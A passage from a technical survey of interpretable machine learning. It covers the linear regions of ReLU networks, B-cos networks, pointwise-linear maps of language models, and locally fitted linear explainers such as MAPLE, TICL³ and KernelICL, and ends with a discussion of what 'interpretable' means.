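Pruning also does not show which of two correlated attributes matters. In one simulation, the outcome depended on $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the pruned networks also kept $x_3$, which was nearly a copy of $x_1$.

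### Small regions and sudden jumps

Høyheim and colleagues prove that almost every case has some neighbourhood in which its linear equation is exact. The proof does not say how large the neighbourhood is, and the equation next door can be very different. In Knauth's network, keep $x_2$ at 1 and vary $x_1$:

| Range of $x_1$ | Active units | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $h_1,\ g_1,\ g_2$ | $6x_1+4x_2-7$ |
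| 1 to 1.25 | $h_1,\ h_3,\ g_1,\ g_2$ | $17x_1+4x_2-18$ |
| Above 1.25 | $h_1,\ h_3,\ g_1$ | $x_1+4x_2+2$ |

Two cases with $x_1=1.2$ and $x_1=1.3$ have similar logits, 6.4 and 7.3, but the coefficient of $x_1$ is 17 for the first and 1 for the second. Both coefficients are correct. Someone who used the coefficient at $(2,\ 1)$ to predict the effect of lowering $x_1$ to 0.5 would expect the logit to fall by 1.5, but it falls by 8.

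In the clothing networks, Chu and colleagues found that about half of the 600 pictures had exactly the same coefficients as the nearest other picture. For the rest, the nearest picture was across a boundary, even though these networks had only ten hidden units.

How many regions can a network have? With one hidden layer of $N$ units and $d$ attributes, each unit cuts the space with one flat boundary, and the largest possible number of pieces is

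$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{N}{j}.$$

With two attributes, three units give at most 7 regions and 32 units give at most 529. If there are at least as many attributes as units, the maximum for $N$ units is $2^N$. The eight first-layer units of a clothing network can divide the space of 784-pixel inputs into 256 regions. The boot and bag pictures produced only 78 patterns, so most regions may contain no real pictures.

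Additional layers can multiply the regions, because each layer can fold the space before the next one cuts it. Two ReLUs are enough to compute

$$t(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying $t$ ten times takes 20 units and gives 1,024 pieces, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. A single layer of 20 units could make at most 21 pieces. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, generalised this folding argument. For $L$ layers with $n_1,\dots,n_L$ units, each at least as wide as the number of attributes, they showed that the maximum is at least

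$$\Bigl(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\Bigl\lfloor\frac{n_l}{d}\Bigr\rfloor^{d}\Bigr)\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n_L}{j}.$$

Four layers of eight units with two attributes can thus have over 150,000 regions.

Carefully chosen weights can achieve this, but trained networks seem to stay far below it. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) studied networks with random starting weights. The average number of regions along a line grew roughly in proportion to the total number of units, however many layers they formed, and training did not change this much. That is reassuring about depth, but a large network still has many units, so a case may be very close to a boundary.

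The distance to the nearest boundary is easy to compute. Let $z_i(x)$ be the input to unit $i$ before the ReLU. Inside a region every $z_i$ is linear, so the distance is

$$r(x)=\min_i\frac{|z_i(x)|}{\lVert\nabla z_i(x)\rVert}.$$

The boundary closest to $(2,\ 1)$ is that of $g_2$, $3/4$ away. The distance for $(1.3,\ 1)$ is only 0.05. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) adds a term to the training loss that pushes boundaries away from the training cases. The ratio is useful for this because multiplying a unit's weights and constant by ten does not change it.

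Larger regions make each explanation valid for more cases, but they do not limit how much the coefficients can change at the boundary. A network could move the boundary at 1.25 away from all its training cases and still have coefficients of 17 on one side and 1 on the other. Local Fidelity Regularization is closer to what a user needs because it penalises the prediction errors that such a change causes, although it does not make the pieces exact.

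### B-cos networks

The pieces of a ReLU network usually have an intercept, and the intercept can carry much of the prediction. Without constants in any layer, the intercept disappears. Arcadia Science (2025) notes that the local slopes of such a ReLU network, multiplied by the inputs, reproduce its output exactly. B-cos networks also do without constants, and they change the units so that the coefficients are easier to read. If $\hat w$ is a unit's weight vector scaled to length one, the unit computes

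$$(\hat w\cdot x)\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\cos(x,\hat w)$ is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 when it is at right angles to them. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. A larger $B$ weakens the response to inputs that match the weights poorly, which pushes training to align the weights with patterns that matter for the task.

With $B=2$, $\hat w=(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x=(5,\ 0)$, the weighted sum is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. The unit is therefore a linear model with coefficients $0.6\times(0.6,\ 0.8)=(0.36,\ 0.48)$, which give $0.36\times5=1.8$. But changing $x$ also changes the cosine, so the local slopes are 0.36 and 0.96, and the slope for the second input is twice its coefficient. Both sets of numbers reproduce the output exactly, so a reader cannot use exact reproduction to choose between them.

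Researchers first developed B-cos networks for images, and *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to language. The method starts with a pretrained model such as BERT, removes the constants, replaces the linear units with B-cos units at $B=1.5$, and trains the result on a classification task. Accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than an ordinary BERT's on news topics and hate speech, and 4.2 points lower on film reviews.

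A word enters the model as a long list of numbers, so no single coefficient has a readable meaning. Wang and colleagues add up the contributions of all the numbers for a word. To test the explanations, they masked the words with the highest contributions and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall means that the explanation found words on which the model relied. The table gives the average fall in percentage points:

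| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| LIME on B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| Local slopes times inputs on B-cos BERT | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| B-cos contributions | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The last two rows compare the two kinds of linear model from the example, and the B-cos coefficients do better on all three tasks. However, slopes describe the effect of small changes, and masking a word is a large one. In another test that used texts joining passages from different classes, the B-cos contributions were ahead on two tasks, but on film reviews a post-hoc method applied to ordinary BERT scored slightly higher, 71.3% against 70.3%.

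### Writing a language model's output as a linear map

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, obtains a linear map from existing language models without retraining them. Nearly every operation in such a model has the form $A(x)\,x$, where $A(x)$ depends on the input. The activation function Swish, for example, is $x$ times $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. Normalisation divides $x$ by a measure of its size, and attention blends information from different words in proportions that also depend on the input. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes every $A(x)$ at the value it took, and multiplies the frozen parts together. The result is one matrix $J_i$ for each token, a word or part of a word, and the model's output vector is

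$$y=\sum_i J_i\,x_i .$$

This reproduces the output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. Golden shows it for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Such a map is too large to read coefficient by coefficient. For the smallest Llama model in the study, each token has a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, so a text of eight tokens has about 75 million coefficients. Golden therefore extracts the main directions of each matrix and looks for the words closest to each direction. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the input directions match words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and some with no clear connection to the text. The output directions match possible next words, such as "most" and "first".

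The tiny error alone does not show that Golden's matrices describe how the model responds to changes in its input. For any function $f$ and any nonzero input $x$, the matrix $f(x)\,x^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ multiplied by $x$ gives exactly $f(x)$, whatever the function does at other inputs. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because they follow the model's actual calculation.

Frozen coefficients can give wrong predictions for nearby inputs. For example, a single Swish unit at $x=-2$ has an output of −0.238 and a frozen coefficient of 0.119. With that coefficient held fixed, raising $x$ to −1.5 would raise the output to −0.179, but the true output falls to −0.274. The coefficient has the wrong sign for the local slope because it leaves out the change in the sigmoid. Normalisation has the same problem. Multiplying its input by 1.01 leaves the true output unchanged but increases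 the frozen version's output by 1%.

Golden's comparison shows that these errors do not cancel out in a full model. Multiplying the ordinary matrix of local slopes by the input gives a result far from the model's output. The frozen matrix does reproduce the output, so the two matrices must differ, and the frozen one gives the wrong effect for at least some small changes. Golden titled an earlier version of the paper *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, but already warned in it that the map becomes extremely different a short distance away. The later version uses the more accurate term "pointwise linear".

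Golden notes that real inputs are words, so a model never receives most of the points near a given text. But replacing one word with another is usually a bigger change than the small ones for which the map already fails, so running the model again is a safer way to find out how a different word would affect the prediction.

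## Fitting a linear model to similar cases at prediction time

The systems described so far need only the network's learned weights, not the training data, to compute coefficients for a new case. Another approach keeps the training data, uses a trained model to find past cases similar to the new one, and fits a regression to those cases to get the coefficients. This is locally weighted regression with a learned measure of similarity. Many cases with different attributes jointly determine each set of coefficients, which reduces the ambiguity that arises when every row has its own context.

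### MAPLE: similarity from a random forest

Each tree in a random forest sorts cases into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions about their attributes. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, use the leaves to measure similarity in a method called MAPLE. In a forest of $T$ trees, the weight of past case $i$ for a new case $x$ is

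$$\pi_i(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_i\text{ shares the leaf of }x\text{ in tree }t\}}{n_t(x)},$$

where $n_t(x)$ is the number of training cases in that leaf. Suppose there are two trees. In the first, the new case shares its leaf with past cases A, B, C and D, and in the second with A and E. Case A gets a weight of $\tfrac12(\tfrac14+\tfrac12)=0.375$, E gets 0.25, and B, C and D get 0.125 each. Trees seldom split on attributes that are irrelevant to the outcome, so such attributes have little influence on the weights.

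An ordinary random forest predicts the weighted average of the past cases' outcomes. MAPLE instead fits a weighted linear regression to those cases and uses it to predict the new case's outcome. Suppose the outcome is three times a single attribute, whose value is 2 for A, 1 for B, C and D, 3 for E, and 2.5 for the new case. The weighted average is about 5.6, which is too low because most of the neighbours have lower values than the new case. The regression has a slope of 3 and predicts 7.5, which is correct.

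MAPLE can use a subset of the attributes in the regression. It ranks the attributes by how much the first split of each tree reduces the variation in the outcome, and keeps as many of the top-ranked ones as predict best on validation data. It uses the same selection for every case. The selection can still be large, with an average of 54 out of 103 attributes kept on one data set about communities.

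The table gives the root mean squared error on new cases, in standard deviations of the outcome:

| Data set | One linear model | Random forest | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.381 |
| Communities | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.688 |
| Crimes | 0.327 | 1.012 | 0.331 |
| Day | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.000 |
| Happiness | 0.001 | 0.644 | 0.001 |
| Housing | 0.560 | 0.486 | 0.419 |
| Music | 0.935 | 0.742 | 0.764 |
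| Red wine | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.778 |

MAPLE does worse than the forest only on the music data. But its three largest improvements over the forest are on Crimes, Day and Happiness, where a single linear model for all cases does just as well. The housing data are better evidence for the method, because there MAPLE clearly beats both the linear model and the forest.

A coefficient of zero in MAPLE may mean that the attribute is irrelevant near the case, or that the outcome jumps at some value of the attribute. Suppose a benefit ends at an income of 20,000 dollars. Most trees will split near that value, so the neighbours of someone who earns 19,900 dollars nearly all earn less than 20,000. Those neighbours have the same outcome, so income gets a coefficient of about zero, although another 200 dollars would change the prediction completely. Plumb and colleagues suggest checking whether most of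 the neighbours' values of the attribute lie to one side of the case's value. If they do, there is probably a jump nearby.

Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *Local Linear Forests*, refine the idea by penalising large slopes and by splitting the trees on what a linear regression leaves unexplained, so that the forest does not use up splits on straight-line effects. They also prove that if the true function is smooth, fitting slopes makes the estimate converge faster than the rate known for ordinary forests.

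### TICL³: similarity from a tabular foundation model

A forest learns what counts as similar from the table at hand, while a tabular foundation model has already trained on many other tables. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, trained such a network on about 35 million artificial tables. Given the labelled rows and the new cases of a new table, it outputs predictions without further training. Along the way, it turns each row into a list of numbers, the row's representation. The network uses the labels from its first stage onward, so the representations can reflect which attributes matter in this table.

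Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use these representations to find similar cases. Their system, TICL³, first obtains a predicted probability $p_i$ and a representation $h_i$ for every row of the training table. The network could copy a row's label if that label were part of the input, so they divide the rows into five parts and process each part with only the labels of the other four.

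TICL³ then fits one linear model to the predictions for the whole table. For a single class, the shared intercept $a$ and coefficients $u$ minimise

$$\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a+u\cdot x_i-p_i)^2+\lambda_1\lVert u\rVert_1+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\lVert u\rVert_2^2 .$$

This is an elastic net, which combines the lasso's L1 penalty with a penalty on squared coefficients. The default strengths are $\lambda_1=0.0025$ and $\lambda_2=0.0075$.

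For each new case, TICL³ finds the 400 rows whose representations point in the most similar direction. If $s_i$ is the cosine of the angle between a row's representation and the new case's, the row's weight is

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{s_i/0.1}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal N}e^{s_j/0.1}},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the set of neighbours. A row with a cosine of 0.9 therefore counts 2.7 times as much as one with 0.8. A second elastic net then fits the errors that the shared model leaves on these rows, $r_i=p_i-a-u\cdot x_i$, by minimising

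$$\frac12\sum_{i\in\mathcal N}\pi_i\,(d+v\cdot x_i-r_i)^2+\lambda_1\lVert v\rVert_1+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\lVert v\rVert_2^2 .$$

The generated model is the sum of the two, with intercept $a+d$ and coefficients $u+v$. As an invented example, take a bank customer whose income is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose debt is 2 above. The score is for repaying a loan:

| | Shared model | Local correction | Sum |
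|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Coefficient of income | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Coefficient of debt | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Score for this customer | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Income contributes 0.27 to this score and debt contributes −0.10.

The penalty shrinks the correction towards zero, but not the sum of the correction and the shared model's coefficients. An attribute with a nonzero coefficient in the shared model therefore stays in the explanation unless the correction cancels it exactly.

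The linear model predicts probabilities directly rather than logits, so its scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. TICL³ clips them to this range and rescales them to add up to 1 across classes. The contributions add up to the score before clipping and rescaling. They also apply to transformed attributes, because TICL³ standardises each column and reshapes its distribution, so a coefficient of 0.18 for income does not correspond to a fixed number of dollars. TICL³ also codes categories as whole numbers, so the linear model treats region 3 as greater than region 2.

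Both regressions learn from the foundation model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. TICL³ resembles LIME in this respect, but it uses real rows instead of altered copies, and its linear model makes the final prediction. If the foundation model is wrong about a whole group of customers, TICL³ will tend to repeat the error.

### What the error bound guarantees

Eisenberg and colleagues prove a limit on how far the linear scores can be from the foundation model's own prediction for the same case. Let $p^*$ and $\hat p$ be the two sets of class scores. Then

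$$\lVert p^*-\hat p\rVert\le\bigl(L\Delta+\epsilon\bigr)\left(1+\frac{\lVert x^*-\bar x\rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_2}}\right).$$

The radius $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the new case's representation and a neighbour's, with all representations scaled to length one. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the shared model's errors change with that distance. The term $\epsilon$ allows for a mismatch between training rows, which the network processes with four-fifths of the labels, and new cases, which it processes with all of them. In the second factor, $x^*$ is the new case's attributes and $\bar x$ is the weighted average of its neighbours' attributes.

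The first factor, $L\Delta+\epsilon$, bounds the error of a simpler correction without slopes, the weighted average of the neighbours' errors. The second factor accounts for the error that slopes could add. The fitted slopes cannot give a higher elastic net objective than zero slopes would, so they can be no larger than $(L\Delta+\epsilon)/\sqrt{\lambda_2}$. Multiplying this limit by the distance between the case and its neighbours' average gives the most that the slopes can add to the error.

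The bound is lowest when there are no slopes, so it does not show that the fitted slopes help. With the default penalty it is also very loose, because $\sqrt{0.0075}\approx0.087$. If a case differs from its neighbours' average by half a standard deviation on each of 20 attributes, the distance is 2.2 and the second factor is about 27. Even if the first factor were only 0.05, the bound would be 1.3, close to 1.41, the largest possible distance between two sets of class probabilities.

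Friedberg and colleagues proved that the slopes bring an improvement, but their proof relies on a particular way of growing trees and does not carry over to a neural network's representations. For TICL³, an experiment that kept the local intercept and removed the local slopes could show whether the slopes help, but Eisenberg and colleagues did not include this among the nine configurations they compared. On ten data sets, adding the whole local correction raised accuracy from 76% to 90%, but it is unclear how much of this gain came from the slopes.

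### Accuracy

Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL³ on four collections of classification problems, with 386 evaluations in total. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent:

| Method | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Best tree method | 84.9 | 86.7 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| MAPLE | 83.0 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
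| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

TICL³ scores 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points below the foundation model and 0.7 to 1.8 points above the best tree method. It was more accurate than CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations. The large gap between TICL³ and logistic regression suggests that one set of coefficients is not enough for many of these problems, unlike most of the seven problems on which Hammer and colleagues tested mesomorphic networks.

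The comparison with trees applies to small tables, because the researchers limited the training data to 1,600 rows. They also ran the tree methods with fixed settings, so tuning might narrow the gap. The row limit affects what counts as "similar" too, since 400 neighbours are a quarter of a 1,600-row table. In a table with fewer than 400 rows, the neighbours include every row, and only the weights make the fit local.

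For numerical outcomes, the researchers used 119 data sets from TALENT and measured the typical error as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation. This error was 0.515 for TICL³, 0.482 for a single pass of TabICLv2, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.571 for MAPLE. They did not test the quality of the explanations for these problems.

### Faster variants and empty explanations

Solving a new regression for every case takes time. Using only 30 neighbours and stopping the local fit after 30 steps instead of 300 makes this faster. Another option is to fit the models in advance. This regional variant groups the training rows by their representations and picks up to 64 typical rows as anchors. For each anchor, it fits an elastic net to the 200 nearest rows, using the foundation model's predictions directly, without a shared model. For a new case, it blends the coefficients and intercepts of the models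 for the eight most similar anchors. The regional models thus serve as a dictionary whose vectors come from separate regressions rather than from joint training with a generator.

The times in the table are averages over the 69 data sets in CC-18. Prediction covers the whole test set of up to 400 cases and, for TICL³, includes the contributions:

| Method | Accuracy | Preparation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
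| TabICLv2, eight passes | 87.35% | 0.95 s | 5.46 s |
| TabICLv2, one pass | 87.10% | 0.49 s | 0.75 s |
| TICL³, 400 neighbours | 85.57% | 5.52 s | 6.85 s |
| TICL³, 30 neighbours | 86.09% | 5.84 s | 1.50 s |
| TICL³, regional models | 85.55% | 6.74 s | 0.85 s |

Every version of TICL³ needs a pass of the foundation model, so it is slower than that pass alone. The version with 30 neighbours is faster and slightly more accurate than the standard version, which uses 400. Eisenberg and colleagues keep 400 as the standard because it did better on one of their tests of the explanations.

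TICL³ saves time when the user wants explanations. On a faster processor, it needed 27 milliseconds to predict and explain a case. Explaining the same predictor with LIME took 14.6 seconds per case, because LIME made 500 altered copies of the case and each copy required a new neighbour search and regression. A user could also apply LIME directly to the foundation model, which avoids the repeated regressions.

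The regional variant is nearly as accurate as the standard version on all four collections, but it often provides no explanation. Every coefficient for the predicted class was zero for 43.8% of the cases in a test on real data and 73.3% in simulated data. The predictions for these cases came entirely from the blended intercepts. This problem, called coefficient collapse, can't be detected from the variant's accuracy.

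The elastic net's formula shows how this can happen. For a single attribute with variance $s^2$ among the neighbours and a positive least-squares slope $\beta$, the penalised slope is

$$\frac{\max(s^2\beta-\lambda_1,\ 0)}{s^2+\lambda_2}.$$

Suppose the neighbours' incomes have a standard deviation of $s=0.5$ and the predicted probability rises by $\beta=0.08$ per unit of income, so that $s^2\beta=0.02$. With the standard penalties, the fitted slope is 0.068. The regional variant uses an L1 penalty of 0.025, ten times the standard one. This exceeds $s^2\beta$, so the fitted slope is zero. Similar cases usually have similar attributes, so $s$ can easily be small enough for the penalty to remove a real effect. The standard version uses a weaker penalty and can also fall back on the shared coefficients.

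### Neighbours chosen by a black box

Anyone can check the generated model's arithmetic, but its coefficients don't explain why the foundation model placed these particular rows close to the case. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined what TabICLv2's representations contain. Using the representations from the stage where TICL³ takes them, a linear classifier could already predict the class with 81.2% accuracy across 49 data sets, compared with 86.4% for the complete network.

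Rows with similar representations therefore tend to belong to the same class, so the choice of neighbours can determine much of the prediction before the regression is fitted, as a satellite image can when it shows which households are poor. The attributes that the network used to choose these neighbours may then have coefficients near zero.

The choice can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of a table's columns. Biloš and colleagues found that reordering the columns could change a foundation model's accuracy on a data set by up to 8 percentage points. Such models usually average over several orders to reduce this effect. TICL³ uses only one, so a bank that reordered its columns might get different neighbours, and different coefficients, for the same customer.

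Small changes in a case can swap its neighbours as well. *Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations* (2026) proves the discontinuity for any list of $k$ nearest neighbours. If two rows are equally far away and compete for the last place, an arbitrarily small shift decides which one gets it. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) gives a condition that rules out a swap. If changing a case by $\delta$ changes every distance by at most $\kappa\lVert\delta\rVert$, the neighbours stay the same as long as

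$$2\kappa\lVert\delta\rVert<d_{(k+1)}-d_{(k)},$$

where $d_{(k)}$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest row. The factor of 2 is there because one distance can grow while the other shrinks. In a table of 1,600 rows, the 400th and 401st distances will usually be almost equal, so the condition protects only against tiny changes.

Swapping one neighbour for another can change the coefficients more when there are fewer neighbours. Three equally weighted neighbours with attribute values of 1, 2 and 3 and outcomes of 1, 2 and 3 give a slope of 1. If the third is replaced by a row with a value of 3 and an outcome of 1, the slope is 0. With 400 neighbours, a single swap has far less effect, because the last neighbour has the smallest weight, at most 1/400 of the total. With 30 neighbours, its weight can be as high as 1/30. Coefficients can still change a great deal if a small change in the attributes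 moves the representation far enough to replace many neighbours at once. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can shift substantially in this way, and that the set of attributes with nonzero coefficients can change too.

### KernelICL: similar cases without coefficients

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, leave out the regression and offer the similar cases themselves as the explanation. Their method, KernelICL, adapts TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, so that its prediction is a weighted average of the recorded outcomes:

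$$\hat y=\sum_i\pi_i\,y_i,\qquad \pi_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma\lVert h-h_j\rVert^2}} .$$

Here $h$ is the new case's representation, and a larger $\gamma$ concentrates the weight on the closest cases. Every past case keeps some weight, and the weights change gradually with $h$, so no case abruptly replaces another in the fit as $h$ changes. Such replacements can occur if the model is fitted to a fixed number of equally weighted neighbours instead.

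A person can inspect such an explanation only if few enough cases matter. Miftachov and colleagues measure how many matter by the perplexity of the weights $\pi_i$, $\exp(-\sum_i\pi_i\ln\pi_i)$. Five equal weights have a perplexity of 5. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8, slightly less than the 3 that three equal weights would have.

On 55 data sets, KernelICL was 82.9% accurate, compared with 83.1% for a single pass of TabICL. But its average perplexity was 29% of the training cases, equivalent to about 1,400 equally weighted cases in a table of 5,000, which is more than anyone could read through. Using only the five nearest cases solves this problem but lowers accuracy to 81.3%.

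In Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, KernelICL was 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than TICL³ on the four collections. They used a fixed $\gamma$. Miftachov and colleagues choose $\gamma$ separately for each data set, but they found that this made little difference to accuracy.

KernelICL's neighbours give some indirect information about the attributes. On diabetes data, the five nearest cases were much closer to the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index than the neighbours found by ordinary distance. A doctor could conclude that the network treats these two measurements as important. But without coefficients, the explanation does not show whether higher glucose raises or lowers the predicted risk for this patient, or by how much.

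## What the generated model explains and what it leaves out

A patient who receives a risk score might ask how the system calculated it, which changes would lower it, why the system gave each measurement its weight, and what causes the disease. A generated linear model fully explains only the calculation. Its coefficients can help answer the other questions, but a reader who takes them as a general explanation can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

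### One patient, four questions

Suppose a clinic predicts heart disease from body mass, blood pressure and age, all standardised, and uses the same three numbers as context and attributes. The network always generates an intercept of −1, and its coefficients follow these rules:

$$w_{\text{mass}}=0.4+0.3\,x_{\text{mass}},\qquad w_{\text{pressure}}=0.3+0.2\,x_{\text{age}},\qquad w_{\text{age}}=0 .$$

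One patient is thin, has high blood pressure and is somewhat older than average:

| | Value | Coefficient | Contribution | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Age | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The contributions and the intercept add up to a logit of −0.1, or a probability of 48%. This sum shows how the model calculated its prediction, and anyone can check it.

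The coefficients alone don't show how the score would change if an input changed. Body mass has a positive coefficient, so gaining weight seems to raise the risk. But a small gain would lower the logit, because it also raises the coefficient, which multiplies a negative value when body mass is below average. Gaining enough weight to reach the average would raise the logit by 0.1. To find the effect of a particular change, the clinic should run the whole network again with the new value.

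Age has a coefficient of zero, but it still affects the prediction because the coefficient of blood pressure depends on it. If the patient were of average age, the coefficient of blood pressure would be 0.3, the logit −0.5 and the probability 38%.

The rules above also show why blood pressure has a coefficient of 0.5 for this patient. But a real generator has thousands or millions of learned weights instead of such rules, and the clinic would see only the resulting coefficients. None of the numbers in the table shows whether lowering the patient's blood pressure would prevent heart disease.

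### Contributions depend on the reference value

A contribution measures an attribute's effect relative to some reference value, here the average. For any set of reference values $r_j$, the same generated model can be written as

$$b+\sum_j w_jx_j=\Bigl(b+\sum_j w_jr_j\Bigr)+\sum_j w_j\,(x_j-r_j).$$

Suppose blood pressure averages 130 with a standard deviation of 15. The patient's reading is then 160, and the coefficient is 0.5/15, or about 0.033 per unit of pressure. The following table changes only the reference value for blood pressure:

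| Reference value | Contribution of blood pressure | Rest of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | −5.43 |
| 130 (average) | 1.00 | −1.10 |
| 140 (a treatment target) | 0.67 | −0.77 |
| 160 (the patient's reading last year) | 0 | −0.10 |

The coefficient and the prediction are the same in every row, but blood pressure dominates the explanation in the first row and is absent from it in the last, where body mass is the most important attribute. A reference of zero is useless here because no living patient has a blood pressure of zero. The average is a suitable reference for comparing the patient with others, as is last year's reading for showing what has changed since then.

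### Whether the model is its own explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model can approximate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does.

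Al-Shedivat and colleagues make a similar argument for contextual explanation networks, whose explanations produce the predictions. For a single case, the explanation agrees exactly with the prediction. However, Rudin's argument applies to a complete model, and the generated model is only the last step of one. The equation for the thin patient could not replace the clinic's network, because it would give wrong scores to patients of other ages. Rudin counts a function too complicated for any human to comprehend as a black box, and most generators are that complicated.

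Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the step from context to coefficients as "still uninterpretable" and suggesting that future systems could select the relevant parts of the context. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) similarly argues that claims that a model is inherently explainable usually cover its individual parts, but that the way the parts combine also needs an explanation. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) add that building contributions into a network does not make them meaningful, because without further constraints they may reflect spurious correlations or interactions between attributes.

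How much the opaque step matters depends on the design. In the Uganda study, the network mostly chose between two linear models, so a reader needs to understand only that choice. When the same data row serves as both the context and the attributes, every attribute can also influence the prediction through the generator.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a reply to Rudin, defends the use of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. It turns explanations into predictors and measures how well they perform. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model trained directly on the outcomes and 0.895 for a predictor built from SHAP explanations. The explanations thus conveyed nearly as much about the task as the interpretable model did. But the paper acknowledges that a predictor built from unfaithful explanations can score well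 for the wrong reasons, an objection that also applies to ProPublica's linear model.

### Several meanings of "interpretable"

Part of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asks researchers to state which meaning they intend. Lipton considers the two criteria from the background section, that a person can work through the model and that its parts have an intuitive meaning. Lipton also considers whether people understand the training algorithm.

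The clinic's system meets these criteria only in part. A doctor can calculate the score from the coefficients in a minute, but not the coefficients themselves. The three attributes have clear meanings. Training by least squares has a single solution unless some attributes are redundant, while a deep network trained twice on the same data can generate different coefficients for the same patient. Ten years after Lipton's paper, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three criteria and calls interpretability ill-defined.

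Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They argue that people need explanations when the formal objective leaves out something they care about. For instance, a bank may want its decisions to be fair but be unable to define fairness completely. A good explanation depends on the user's expertise, the time available and the purpose. For example, a rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for one decision, while someone looking for bias needs the general pattern across decisions.

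Generated models suit the applicant better than the auditor. *NIMO* (2025) is meant to serve both. It combines one set of coefficients for everyone, which describe each attribute's effect at the average case, with a network that corrects them for individuals. An auditor can start from a single list of effects, but still has to look at the network's corrections to understand a decision about an unusual applicant.

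### Causes in the world

Doshi-Velez and Kim treat causality as a separate requirement, meaning that when changing an input changes the model's output, the same change must occur in the real system. Lipton describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that lowered their risk.

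A generated model can reproduce this error even when its arithmetic and local slope are correct. Its coefficients can also change with the choice of variables. In another of Lipton's examples, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Even when changing an attribute does change the score, it may not change the outcome. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the attributes in a common credit score, by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. This raises their score without changing their ability to repay.

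### When LIME recovers the generated coefficients

Al-Shedivat and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to connect generated models with post-hoc explanations. The coefficients that LIME fits to a two-class contextual explanation network should be close to the generated ones. The theorem requires a deterministic generator whose coefficients change by at most $L$ times the change in the context.

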